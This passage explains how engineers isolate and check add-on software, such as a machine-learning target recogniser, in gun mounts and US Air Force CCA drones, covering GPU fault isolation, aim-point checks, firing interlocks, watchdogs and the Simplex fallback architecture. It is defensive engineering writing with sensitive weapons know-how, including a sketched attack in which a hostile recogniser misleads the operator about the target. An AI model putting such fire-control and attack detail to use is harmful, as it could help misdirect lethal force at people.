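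The FAA uses the term "interference channel" for any property of the chip or its system software that may let programs interfere with each other. At the two highest levels, applicants have to find these channels and check that their remedies work. They also have to show that the programs' combined demands stay within what the chip can supply, even in the worst case. Finally, they need a way to detect failures inside the chip and keep the effects within the equipment that contains it. This can include a "safety net" that doesn't depend on the chip.

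The most important question for add-on modules is whether engineers may test them separately. The FAA allows this if the system has "robust partitioning" of resources and time. Robust time partitioning means that no partition exceeds its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or all running. On the gun mount, fire control would have to finish within its 8 milliseconds in both cases. The engineers could then test a retrained recogniser without repeating fire control's timing tests.

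Without robust partitioning, developers may test a program separately only if they have shown that the interference affecting it has been removed or controlled. Otherwise they have to test all the programs together on the actual chip in its final configuration. If a recogniser that changes every month shares the chip with fire control, they could have to repeat fire control's tests every month. The FAA also warns that simulations are less likely than tests on the real chip to reveal errors, because much of the interference happens inside proprietary mechanisms.

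The guidance does not cover moving running programs between cores. It also excludes simultaneous multithreading, in which one physical core acts as several virtual ones, because the FAA considers that industry and regulators do not yet know enough about it. Both features are common in modern processors, and a design can still use either one if the applicant justifies it separately.

### Graphics chips

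Target recognisers often need a graphics chip (GPU), which performs the same calculation on many numbers at once. If the recogniser is the only program using the gun mount's GPU, a crash there removes the aim points but affects nothing else. Isolation is harder when a second module, such as another supplier's mission planner, needs the same chip. NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, offers several ways to share a GPU that differ sharply in how far a fault can spread.

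With *time-slicing*, programs take turns on the GPU, each with its own context (its memory mappings and other GPU state). Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, found that after a fatal fault, NVIDIA's driver shuts down all the work in the faulty program's scheduling group and leaves the other groups alone. An NVIDIA technical brief also lists fault tolerance for time-shared virtual GPUs, though it rates hardware partitions higher. Amazon Web Services (AWS), in *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, describes time-slicing as sharing "without isolation". AWS is comparing it with hardware barriers, which time-slicing lacks. The separation between programs depends on NVIDIA's driver and firmware, and weapon designers can't inspect much of that code because it is closed.

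NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (MPS) makes better use of a GPU by letting programs run on it at the same time in one shared context. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, each program's memory is fully isolated, but a fatal fault in one program affects every program on that GPU, and all of them have to exit before the service accepts new work. If one of the programs also uses a second GPU, the fault spreads to the programs there too. A supplier's claim of "isolated memory" therefore does not establish that a crash in one program will leave the others running.

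Liu and colleagues confirmed this by deliberately triggering faults on four GPU models. Of the 14 kinds of fault that a program could trigger, 12 shut down the other programs sharing the chip. The researchers then changed about 1,000 lines of NVIDIA's open driver code. When a program makes an illegal memory access, their version redirects the access to a dummy page, then freezes and ends that program while the others keep running. This contained all nine kinds of memory fault. The other five kinds occur in the chip's processing units and are handled by closed firmware, so the researchers could only speed up recovery, which they did by keeping standby programs ready. In a test with a language model, throughput returned to normal after 355 milliseconds. A vehicle crossing in front of the gun mount at 15 metres a second would move about 5 metres in that time.

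NVIDIA warns that killing a faulty module under MPS while it still has work on the GPU can make other programs hang or corrupt their results. MPS has a safe termination command, but it does not work on Tegra, NVIDIA's line of chips for embedded computers. A host on such a chip would need another way to remove a recogniser that shares the GPU.

A newer option gives each MPS program exclusive use of some of the chip's processing units. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* describes "partial error isolation" in this mode, starting with driver version r610, because the driver can now identify which program caused a fault in a processing unit. Support on embedded boards needs checking, since one user reported on NVIDIA's forum (*STATIC PARTITIONING FAILED WITH NVIDIA MPS ON JETSON ORIN NANO*) that the service would not start in this mode on a small embedded computer.

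*Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) provides the strongest barrier. It divides the chip into as many as seven hardware partitions. According to NVIDIA, each partition has its own section of cache, memory controllers and paths to memory, so it keeps its speed even when another overloads its own share. The company also says that a failure in one partition does not affect programs in the others. These are the manufacturer's own claims, although Liu and colleagues also describe MIG's fault isolation as strong. Overheating or a serious hardware error can still force a reset of the whole GPU, which stops every partition.

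None of these methods necessarily protects the fire-control loop on the main processor. On many embedded computers, the GPU and the processor cores share main memory, so a busy GPU can slow fire control just as a busy core can. MemGuard's counters would not register this because they measure only the cores' traffic. The FAA exempts some graphics processors from its multi-core requirements, but it lists them with cores that share no memory or cache, so a GPU that shares main memory does not clearly qualify. Nesti and colleagues also point out that GPUs take varying amounts of time to do the same kind of work, especially when several neural networks share one GPU.

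### The cost in unused capacity

Stronger isolation usually leaves more of the hardware idle. If a typical fire-control pass takes 3 milliseconds, the processor is idle for the other 5 milliseconds of the window, or a quarter of every cycle. A more flexible scheduler could give that time to the recogniser, but the recogniser's speed would then depend on fire control, and tests of either program alone would be a poorer guide to how it performs in service.

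On a four-core chip, the simplest way to avoid interference is to switch off three cores. This also meets the single-core condition of seL4's proofs, but it loses three-quarters of the processing power. The designers could instead run fire control and the monitoring partition on one core for the first 10 milliseconds while the other three wait, and then give all four cores to the recogniser. The recogniser would get four times as much processor time as on a single core, and about 38% of the chip's processor time would go unused. Bandwidth budgets let all the cores run throughout, but slow down programs that need a lot of memory traffic.

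MIG wastes capacity in a different way, because its partitions come in only a few fixed sizes. A recogniser that needs a fifth of the GPU is too big for a one-seventh partition, so it would have to take at least two-sevenths and leave almost a third of that idle. Liu and colleagues add that operators can't resize the partitions without first stopping the work running on them. If an updated recogniser outgrows its partition, the crew would have to take the recogniser out of service before giving it more of the GPU.

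## Checking what a module may ask the weapon or aircraft to do

The gun mount needs the recogniser's aim points, so one channel out of the recogniser's partition has to stay open. The host has to check every message sent through that channel, because the recogniser could otherwise cause harm.

### Six checks on one aim point

Suppose each message from the recogniser consists of four whole numbers: a message number, the camera frame number, a bearing and an elevation. Both angles are in hundredths of a degree. Bearings are measured from the vehicle's centre line, positive to the right, and the mount may turn up to 60 degrees either way. In frame 4,120 the recogniser finds another vehicle 12.4 degrees to the right, so it writes 1,240 as the bearing. At the start of its next pass, the fire-control loop copies the message into its own memory and checks the copy.

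| Check | Rule | This message | A message that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Aim points come only through the recogniser's channel | Right channel | An aim point from the mission planner |
| Format | Four whole numbers of fixed length | Correct | A message with no elevation |
| Range | Bearing within 60 degrees of the centre line | 12.4 degrees | 170 degrees |
| Age | Camera took the frame no more than 200 ms ago | 100 ms | 240 ms |
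| Rate | No more than ten messages a second | Tenth in the last second | Eleventh in the last second |
| Permission | The current mode lets suggestions move the barrel | Tracking mode | The same message in maintenance mode |

The kernel performs the first check by allowing only the recogniser's partition to write to this channel, so the message doesn't need to name its sender. If the recogniser ran on a separate computer, other machines on the network might impersonate it, and each message would need a cryptographic code that only the recogniser's computer could produce. In both cases, an intruder who has taken over the recogniser would still pass this check.

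Whole numbers prevent an error that fractions could cause in the next two checks. Computers usually store fractions in a format that includes a value called "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is greater or less than another number is false. A host that rejects bearings above 60 or below minus 60 would therefore accept it, while a host that accepts only bearings between those limits would reject it. The fixed length also means that the checks take about the same time on every pass and fit easily into fire control's 8-millisecond window.

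When a number is out of range, the host can either reject it or clip it to the nearest permitted value. Clipping a position is dangerous because it can send the barrel somewhere nobody suggested, as when the host clips a bearing of 170 degrees to 60. Clipping works better for speed because it doesn't change the destination. The mount turns at up to 30 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees per pass. A command limiter, a host function that clips commands to a permitted range, can cap each step at 0.6 degrees, so a barrel pointing at 9 degrees takes six passes to reach 12.4. However, flight tests have exposed weaknesses in limiters.

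A bearing can also be inside the permitted arc but impossible for the target to have reached. At 500 metres, a vehicle crossing at 15 metres a second moves about 0.17 degrees in the tenth of a second between suggestions. If the next suggestion is 12 degrees away, the vehicle would have had to cover 105 metres in that time, at about three times the speed of sound. The host should treat that suggestion as referring to a new target.

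The age check counts from when the camera took the frame. The host records when each frame arrived, so the recogniser only has to return the frame's number and doesn't need a clock. Under the schedule described earlier, an aim point from an ordinary frame is 100 milliseconds old when the loop first uses it and 180 when the loop last uses it. A crowded frame delays the next aim point by one pass, which raises the final age to 200. A limit of 200 milliseconds therefore allows for one slow frame. A vehicle crossing at 15 metres a second moves 3 metres in that time. The loop has to repeat the check on every pass, because otherwise it would keep using the last aim point indefinitely if the recogniser hung. The check does not catch a recogniser that puts the latest frame number on an old result.

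Rate limits matter most when messages wait in a queue, because one module can fill the queue and delay messages from the others. The recogniser's channel holds only the latest message, so messages cannot build up there. But an eleventh message in one second still shows that something is wrong with the recogniser, and the host can count that as a reason to remove the module.

The last check depends on the system's current mode. While a technician is working beside the barrel, even a correct request from a module must not move it. The host must keep the mode in its own memory and accept changes only from the crew's controls. One of the US Air Force's drones has a switch of this kind. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), the ground crew turned on the autonomy mode from a console, and the mission software then carried out an operator's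 commands.

A message can pass all six checks and still be wrong, for instance if the vehicle at 12.4 degrees is an ambulance.

### Programs and people as confused deputies

Capabilities protected the logging service from the confused deputy attack described earlier, because the recogniser had to supply its own right to the file. The same remedy does not work for the fire-control loop. The loop has the right to command the motors, and its job is to use that right to act on the recogniser's suggestions. If the recogniser had to supply its own right to the motors, there would be little point in isolating it.

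Any trusted program that takes requests can have this weakness. Suppose technicians use a calibration service to change the gun mount's turning limits. A supplier wants its recogniser to read the camera's alignment from this service, so the designers add a channel between them. The service's programmers never expected hostile requests, so it carries out any correctly formed message. An intruder in the recogniser tells the service to widen the arc from 60 degrees to 180. The loop then accepts a bearing of 170 degrees because it checks against the new limits.

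Every barrier worked in this example, and the recogniser never touched the limits itself. To prevent the attack, the calibration service must check each request against the rights of the program that sent it. It needs a separate channel for each sender and a list of what each may ask for. The recogniser's list would include reading the alignment but not changing the limits. The service should also refuse all changes to the limits outside maintenance mode.

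The operator can also be a confused deputy, because the operator has the right to consent to firing and the recogniser can influence what the operator sees. If the recogniser drew its own boxes on the screen, a hostile version could draw one around a tank while sending the loop the bearing of a bus beside it. The operator would then consent to firing at the tank while the gun pointed at the bus. The host should therefore draw the marker itself, using the aim point that the loop has checked and is following. Consent should also lapse when the aim point jumps to a new target. Otherwise the recogniser could get consent for one vehicle and then switch to another.

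### A separate path for firing

The firing circuit should not depend on any of these programs being right. On the gun mount, four contacts sit in series between the power supply and the firing circuit, so current flows only when all four are closed. The commander closes the first with an arming key, and the operator closes the second by pulling the trigger. The fire-control loop closes the third when the barrel has settled on its aim point.

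The fourth is a switch on the mount's turning ring. A raised section of the ring, called a cam, pushes the switch open whenever the barrel points towards the driver's hatch. The switch uses no software, so if an intruder widened the turning limits through the calibration service, the barrel could swing over the hatch but the gun could not fire there.

The recogniser has no connection to any of the four contacts, so no message it sends can fire the gun by itself. But each contact is another part that can fail and stop the gun from firing when the crew needs it. The separate path also does little to keep the gun from firing at the wrong target, because the cam responds only to the direction of the barrel and the operator may have only a few seconds to look at the screen.

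Guided missiles are harder to protect in this way because they need target data before launch. An arming switch can cut power to the launcher, but it cannot verify the coordinates in the missile's memory. The host has to check those coordinates as it would an aim point, and the operator has to consent to those particular coordinates.

### How authority determines the testing a module needs

The US Department of Defense's safety standard MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012, links how much testing software needs to how much authority it has. Engineers place each software function in one of five control categories, then combine the category with the severity of the worst accident the function could contribute to. The result sets a "level of rigor" for analysis and testing. The table shows the resulting levels for the most severe class of accident, which includes any that could kill someone.

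| Category | What the software can do | Analysis and testing required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of safe intervention | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | The same as category 1 |
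| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazard | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but no operator action is necessary to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
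| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-related equipment nor provides safety-related information | No safety-specific work |

If the recogniser could aim and fire the gun and nothing could stop it, it would be in category 1. With the loop's checks, the operator's consent and the cam switch in place, the designers could argue for category 3, where its code would not need a safety analysis. This is useful for a machine-learning module, because most of its behaviour comes from numbers produced in training, and reviewers can learn little from reading the code about when it will mistake a tractor for a tank.

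The argument for category 3 works only if the protections are independent and cover every hazard the engineers have identified. The loop's checks and the cam switch therefore become safety-critical, and some of the effort saved on the recogniser has to go into them. These parts are small and seldom change, so the trade-off is usually worthwhile.

The categories depend on what a function may do, so a change in permissions can matter more than a change in code. If the gun mount's designers let the recogniser's suggestions move the barrel while a technician was working beside it, the operator's consent and the cam switch would not protect the technician from the moving barrel. The engineers would have to reclassify the function, even though the recogniser's code had not changed.

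### Mission software on the US Air Force's drones

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) provides the fullest public record of this kind of arrangement. No well-known public account describes how a naval or ground fire-control system checks requests from an add-on module. The system that failed on the Yorktown controlled the ship's machinery, and a person entered the bad number, so that case doesn't show how such a check works.

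On the CCA, the mission autonomy is the add-on module and the flight autonomy is part of the host. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted an Air Force officer who called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". The module has far more to do than the gun mount's recogniser. According to FlightGlobal's *US Air Force confirms selection of first autonomous fighter coming by year-end* (2026), its first tasks will be using air-to-air weapons and communicating with crewed aircraft, including taking instructions from their pilots and sending back sensor data.

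The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the government-owned standard that separates the two kinds of software and defines how they connect. The U.S. Air Force's public claims for it are mostly about competition. In *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, officials said the standard would let them run any supplier's algorithms on any compliant aircraft and avoid dependence on one company. The statement does not mention crashes, timing overruns or checking commands.

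Two flights in February 2026 tested the connection. General Atomics announced the first on 12 February. Its YFQ-42A drone flew with Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace, and an operator on the ground sent the drone commands for more than four hours. The second, on 24 February, was the in-flight switch mentioned earlier. Anduril's YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's software, Hivemind, performed a list of test tasks. Anduril's Lattice for Mission Autonomy then repeated them before the drone returned to land.

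Other aircraft have made similar switches. General Atomics says its older MQ-20 switched between Hivemind and the company's own software during a flight in 2025. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* lists a Northrop Grumman aircraft on which Hivemind flew patrol and attack manoeuvres before Northrop's Prism software took over again. It also says Sidekick and Hivemind have each flown on both CCA prototypes.

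Together, these flights are good evidence that mission software is interchangeable, but it is less certain how quickly engineers can exchange it. Open Arsenal says moving software between aircraft takes hours rather than months. However, ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026) reports that Anduril's team had worked with Shield AI "for the past several months" to integrate Hivemind, though later exchanges may be faster than the first.

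The flights are much weaker evidence that a crash in the mission software would stay contained. In a planned switch, both programs are working and the timing is known in advance. To test containment, engineers would have to crash Hivemind in the middle of a turn, trap it in an endless loop or make it send a stream of forbidden commands, and then measure whether the flight autonomy kept control. No public account of these flights describes such a test, though the Air Force may have done this work in simulators or on the ground without publishing it. The February flight is encouraging in one respect, because the YFQ-44A took off and reached its test area before Hivemind was active.

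The one publicly reported crash of a CCA prototype seems to have begun in the autopilot, which is part of the software that keeps the aircraft stable, so confining the mission software would not have prevented it. A YFQ-42A crashed in California in April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reported that General Atomics blamed the autopilot for miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The YFQ-42A was flying again about a month later, after a software fix.

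### The missile firings

Both drones have since fired AIM-120 air-to-air missiles at targets that existed only as data. The YFQ-44A fired its missile over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, apparently on the 10th, the date of an Air Force photograph (Healy's *Test phase*). New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) called that missile live, but an Air Force spokesperson described it as inert in Stassis's *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The YFQ-42A fired its missile from its internal bay in November.

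An Anduril executive, quoted in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), said that in the July firing the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. New Atlas says Lattice found the target and locked on to it, but the executive's wording suggests that the track came from elsewhere. The target was also simulated, so the drone's sensors had nothing physical to find. Neither account identifies the program that sent the release command to the missile.

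Even less is public about the November firing. Neither DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) nor General Atomics' own announcement, *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), names the mission software on board. Sidekick flew on the same type of aircraft in February, but that doesn't establish that it was used in the firing.

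The Air Force says that a human operator always decides whether to release a weapon. One of its generals also said that the tests showed the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if a person makes the decision and software carries out the steps. On the gun mount, the operator's finger closes an electrical contact, but a drone receives consent as a message over a radio link, which software has to recognise and act on. The release path therefore cannot be wholly separate from software, and its safety depends on which programs can create or alter that message. Public accounts do not describe those programs or any physical interlocks behind them.

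The Air Force built up to the July firing in stages. The drone first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, later tests confirmed the data link between aircraft and weapon and showed in simulation that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. This is evidence that permitted commands get through, but the published accounts do not mention any test of whether the aircraft would refuse a forbidden one.

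An Australian test in December 2025 went further in one respect, because the missile destroyed a real target drone. According to Boeing (2025), the crew of an F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target and shared the data with Boeing's MQ-28 drone and an E-7A radar aircraft. The MQ-28 moved into position and fired after receiving authorization from the E-7A. Since the target data and the authorization came from different aircraft, a fault on the fighter could have supplied a bad track but could not have authorized the shot. Boeing did not describe how the MQ-28 would have handled a false authorization.

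### Choosing the mission software

The Air Force has not yet chosen the mission software for its first CCAs. On 17 June 2026, it ordered production aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril and gave six companies six-year software contracts. It then funded three of those six companies (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) to develop their software further. The inclusion of Anduril's software, Lattice, was a change, since Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported in February that the Air Force was not considering it for the first batch.

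The three companies have six months to bring their software as close as they can to the standard for operational use. That period ends in mid-December 2026 if it began on the day of the announcement. The Air Force will then keep one or two of the companies for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The choice will not be final, because the Air Force can buy licences from any of the six at any time and plans a large fly-off after three years. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

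This arrangement makes the host's checks more important. Engineers who build a host for one supplier's program can learn that program's quirks and allow for them, but a CCA may run software from six companies, each of which will keep changing its product. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Navy, the Marine Corps and US Special Operations Command have agreed with the Air Force on a common baseline that includes A-GRA. A weakness in the standard could therefore affect several services' aircraft.

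Testing has moved on to groups of aircraft. In November 2026, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation and used tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis's *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026). By 3 December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, the first large exercise for the Air Force's own CCAs. The exercise focuses on networks and command and control.

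Part of the exercise concerns how an operator's decision reaches the aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing CCAs for service, said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain. One of the questions he wanted it to answer was "Does the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?" (Trevithick and Altman, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, 2026). The Air Force has declined to discuss its test plans and told DefenseScoop that it would release only "limited details" afterwards.

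## Detecting a failed module and falling back to simpler software

The host can check an aim point and reject a bad one, but this check doesn't help when the recogniser crashes and stops sending aim points. The host has to detect that the output has stopped, stop following old commands and switch to simpler software before the barrel can cause harm.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The recogniser's aim points could serve as its heartbeat, provided it also reports when it finds nothing. Otherwise the host would receive no message whether the field was empty or the recogniser had crashed.

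The heartbeat has to come from the part of the program that analyses the images. If a separate thread sends it, that thread can keep sending it while the analysis is stuck in an endless loop. A better heartbeat includes the number of the last frame the recogniser finished, so the host can check that the number keeps rising.

This still shows only that the recogniser is processing frames. The host could test recognition by occasionally giving it a stored image with a vehicle at a known bearing. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) calls for checks on testable parts immediately before a safety-related operation. It also requires that, after several failed transfers in a row between processors, the system alert the operator and stop sending safety-related data over that link until it can run diagnostic checks.

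The program that counts missed heartbeats can itself stop, for instance if the kernel freezes. A watchdog timer covers this case. It is a hardware counter that reaches zero unless software keeps resetting it. On the gun mount, the monitoring partition could reset a 50-millisecond watchdog once per cycle, after confirming that fire control has finished its pass. If the kernel freezes, the resets stop, and within 50 milliseconds the watchdog cuts power to the motors and restarts the computer.

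A watchdog timer may never expire if the software gets stuck in a loop that keeps resetting it, so NATO requires designs that prevent this. The watchdog must also keep working if the processor's main clock fails, so it usually needs its own clock.

### Restarting from a clean copy

When the recogniser crashes, the host revokes its permissions, erases its memory and loads a fresh copy from storage that the recogniser cannot write to. Before running the copy, the host calculates the copy's checksum and compares it with a stored value to check whether the file has changed. NASA's *SWE-134* requires safety-critical software to begin in a known safe state at first start and after every restart.

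The host should check a restarted recogniser before relying on it. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described a cautious way to replace software in a running control system. The new program receives live data, but the system only monitors its output until the output settles. A restarted recogniser could go through the same trial. It will have lost its record of which vehicle it was following, so any consent the operator gave before the crash should lapse.

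Restarting does not remove the bug. If a frame with 33 vehicles crashed the recogniser, the vehicles are probably still in view when it restarts, and it crashes again. The host therefore needs a restart limit, such as three restarts in ten minutes, after which the recogniser stays off until the crew turns it on. A drawback of the limit is that an enemy who discovers what crashes the recogniser can use it to keep the recogniser off.

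### How quickly the host must react

Designers can check their timing with a simple rule:

detection time + switching time + recovery time < time to hazard

Detection time runs from the failure until the host detects it. Switching time is how long the host takes to put the fallback in control, and recovery time is how long the fallback takes to make the system safe. The time to hazard is how long the failed module's last command would take to cause harm.

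An aim point gives the barrel a place to stop, but a turning speed does not. Suppose a supplier's recogniser sends turning speeds so that the barrel follows moving vehicles more smoothly. It orders the mount to turn right at its top speed of 30 degrees a second and then crashes. If a soldier is climbing onto the vehicle 10 degrees to the right of the barrel, the barrel will reach the soldier in 333 milliseconds.

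The host could wait for three missed messages before acting, or the designers could make every speed order expire after 100 milliseconds. The table is based on the assumption that the motors can slow the barrel by 300 degrees per second each second, so stopping from top speed takes 100 milliseconds.

| | Three missed messages | Order expires after 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 300 ms | 100 ms |
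| Switching | One 20 ms pass | None, because the loop drops the order itself |
| Travel before braking | 9.6 degrees | 3 degrees |
| Recovery (braking) | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total time | 420 ms | 200 ms |
| Total travel | 11.1 degrees | 4.5 degrees |

If the system waits for three messages, the barrel is only 0.4 degrees from the soldier when it starts braking. It needs 1.5 degrees to stop, so it hits the soldier. If orders expire instead, the barrel stops less than halfway to the soldier.

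A crowded frame makes the recogniser's message 20 milliseconds late, and the short expiry doesn't allow for that delay. The mount would then brake for one pass and speed up again. This does little harm, but one late message is a poor reason to shut the recogniser down. The host can therefore let each order lapse after 100 milliseconds but remove the recogniser only after three missed messages.

### The Simplex architecture

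A module can also send every message on time and still steer the system into danger. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture partly to address this problem. They wanted factories and armed forces to be able to upgrade control software without shutting anything down.

The standard protection was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority output. But every copy has the same bugs, and Sha and colleagues pointed out that voting also makes upgrades awkward. If only a minority of the computers get the new version, the others outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If the majority get it and it has a bug, the system fails.

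Simplex instead uses two different programs. The high-performance controller may be too complex to verify. The fallback controller may perform less well, but it is simple enough to verify and keeps the system safe. A monitor lets the high-performance controller stay in control only while the fallback could still return the system to a safe state.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrated the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They restrict the fast program to rearranging the items, so that it cannot change, add or delete any, and they set a timer. If the fast program finishes in time, a short check shows whether the list is in order. If it is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct whatever faults the fast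 program has.

The monitor often can't check whether a command to a vehicle or weapon is correct, but it can check whether the fallback could still recover after the command. Sha would reject any command that might lead to instability and allow the rest. His example from service is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws Boeing developed for the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

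Some fallbacks are a single manoeuvre. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback rolls the aircraft and pulls up, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. (Test aircraft flown by AI have comparable cut-offs, known as safety trips.)

### The recoverable region

The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the system becomes unsafe, because a moving object takes time to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and as recoverable if the fallback can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Every recoverable state is admissible, but in some admissible states it is already too late for the fallback to prevent a violation.

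The gun mount's limit of 60 degrees from the centre line is easy to enforce on aim points, but a speed order has no destination to check. If the fallback simply brakes, the barrel's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or speed² ÷ 600. A barrel turning outwards is therefore in a recoverable state if

position + speed² ÷ 600 ≤ 60 degrees

A barrel turning at 30 degrees a second needs 1.5 degrees to stop. At 58 degrees, the fallback can still stop it inside the arc, at 59.5. At 59 degrees, the barrel is still inside the arc, but the fallback cannot stop it before 60.5, which is outside.

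The monitor also needs a margin because it checks only once per pass. The same paper describes a common method of shrinking the region by the most the state can change in one time step. At top speed the barrel moves 0.6 degrees per pass, so the monitor must switch once the barrel is past 57.9 degrees. If it waited one more pass, the barrel might not stop in time. At lower speeds, the margin must also allow for the recogniser speeding up the barrel during the pass.

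### Handing control back

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. If the monitor used the same limit for switching to the fallback and switching back, it could alternate rapidly between the two. The fallback would slow the barrel until its state was recoverable, the monitor would return control to the recogniser, the recogniser would speed the barrel up, and the monitor would have to switch to the fallback again within a fraction of a second. The barrel would jerk, and the crew might not know which program was in control.

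The remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it. The gun mount's monitor might take control at 57.9 degrees but return it only when the barrel is stationary and within 50 degrees of the centre line.

Even one switch can cause a jolt if the two controllers' commands differ greatly. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the commands with changing weights. This should make the change smoother, but a faulty module keeps some control until its weight reaches zero, which makes blending a poor choice when the barrel is about to hit someone.

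### What the guarantee depends on

Simplex can guarantee safety only if the monitor and the fallback keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one breaks the guarantee. Simplex therefore needs the barriers around memory and processor time described earlier. *S3A* (2012) describes a stronger version that puts the monitor and the fallback on a separate chip from the complex controller.

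Sha and colleagues also designed a version with three computers, in which two monitor the one in control and can vote to replace it. They proved that the replacement happens within twice the longest sampling period after a violation becomes detectable. With 20-millisecond passes, replacement would take at most 40 milliseconds, during which the gun mount could turn 1.2 degrees.

The fallback also has to be right for the machine it controls, which is difficult to prove in advance for many controllers. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof. This widens the choice of fallback, but the checks need processor time in every cycle.

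Even a proven fallback can fail after battle damage. If the gun mount loses half its braking power, it needs 3 degrees to stop from top speed, and a monitor that still switched at 57.9 degrees could let the barrel reach 61.5. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, added a second monitor, which measures how uncertain the machine's behaviour has become, and a fallback that tolerates some physical failures. They claim to handle only a class of such failures, and no fallback can brake a mount whose motors have stopped working.

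### Neural networks on a pendulum and a rover

Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. They invited audiences to put bugs into the running control software, and reported that the bugs could not make the control worse. Their report contains no measurements. In September 2025, Nesti and colleagues published a much more detailed test with neural networks, on a similar pendulum and a small wheeled rover.

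Both machines used one chip with a hypervisor called CLARE. One virtual machine ran the neural network under Linux, while the other handled the sensors needed for safety, the motors, the monitor and the fallback. On the pendulum, the second virtual machine sent the pole's position and speed to the network and received a motor command. The network was tiny, with 769 adjustable numbers.

The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. It combined the angles and speeds of the pole and its arm into an "instability index", which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and switched back only when the index fell below 0.1. It also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time. In the published example, someone pushes the pole, the network begins to lose control of it, the fallback restores its balance,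 and the network takes over again.

In 10,000 samples, the round trip between the two virtual machines, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The control period was 4 milliseconds, so the slowest trip left only 24 microseconds to spare. A late answer need not make the pole fall, because the monitor can switch to the fallback, but if answers were often late, the network would rarely control the pole.

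The researchers left out the one-step margin, partly because the computer had little time. They judged the risk small because they had estimated the recoverable region cautiously. When they varied their model of the pendulum by 5% and tested points along the region's edge, the fallback worked from every point they tested. They acknowledge that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

The rover drove along a corridor of about 20 metres. Its monitor used distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures range with laser light, rather than equations for a recoverable region. As the rover approached an obstacle, it passed through three zones. The fallback limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second in the first zone and 1 metre a second in the next, and stopped it in the last. After a stop, a person had to approve returning control to the network.

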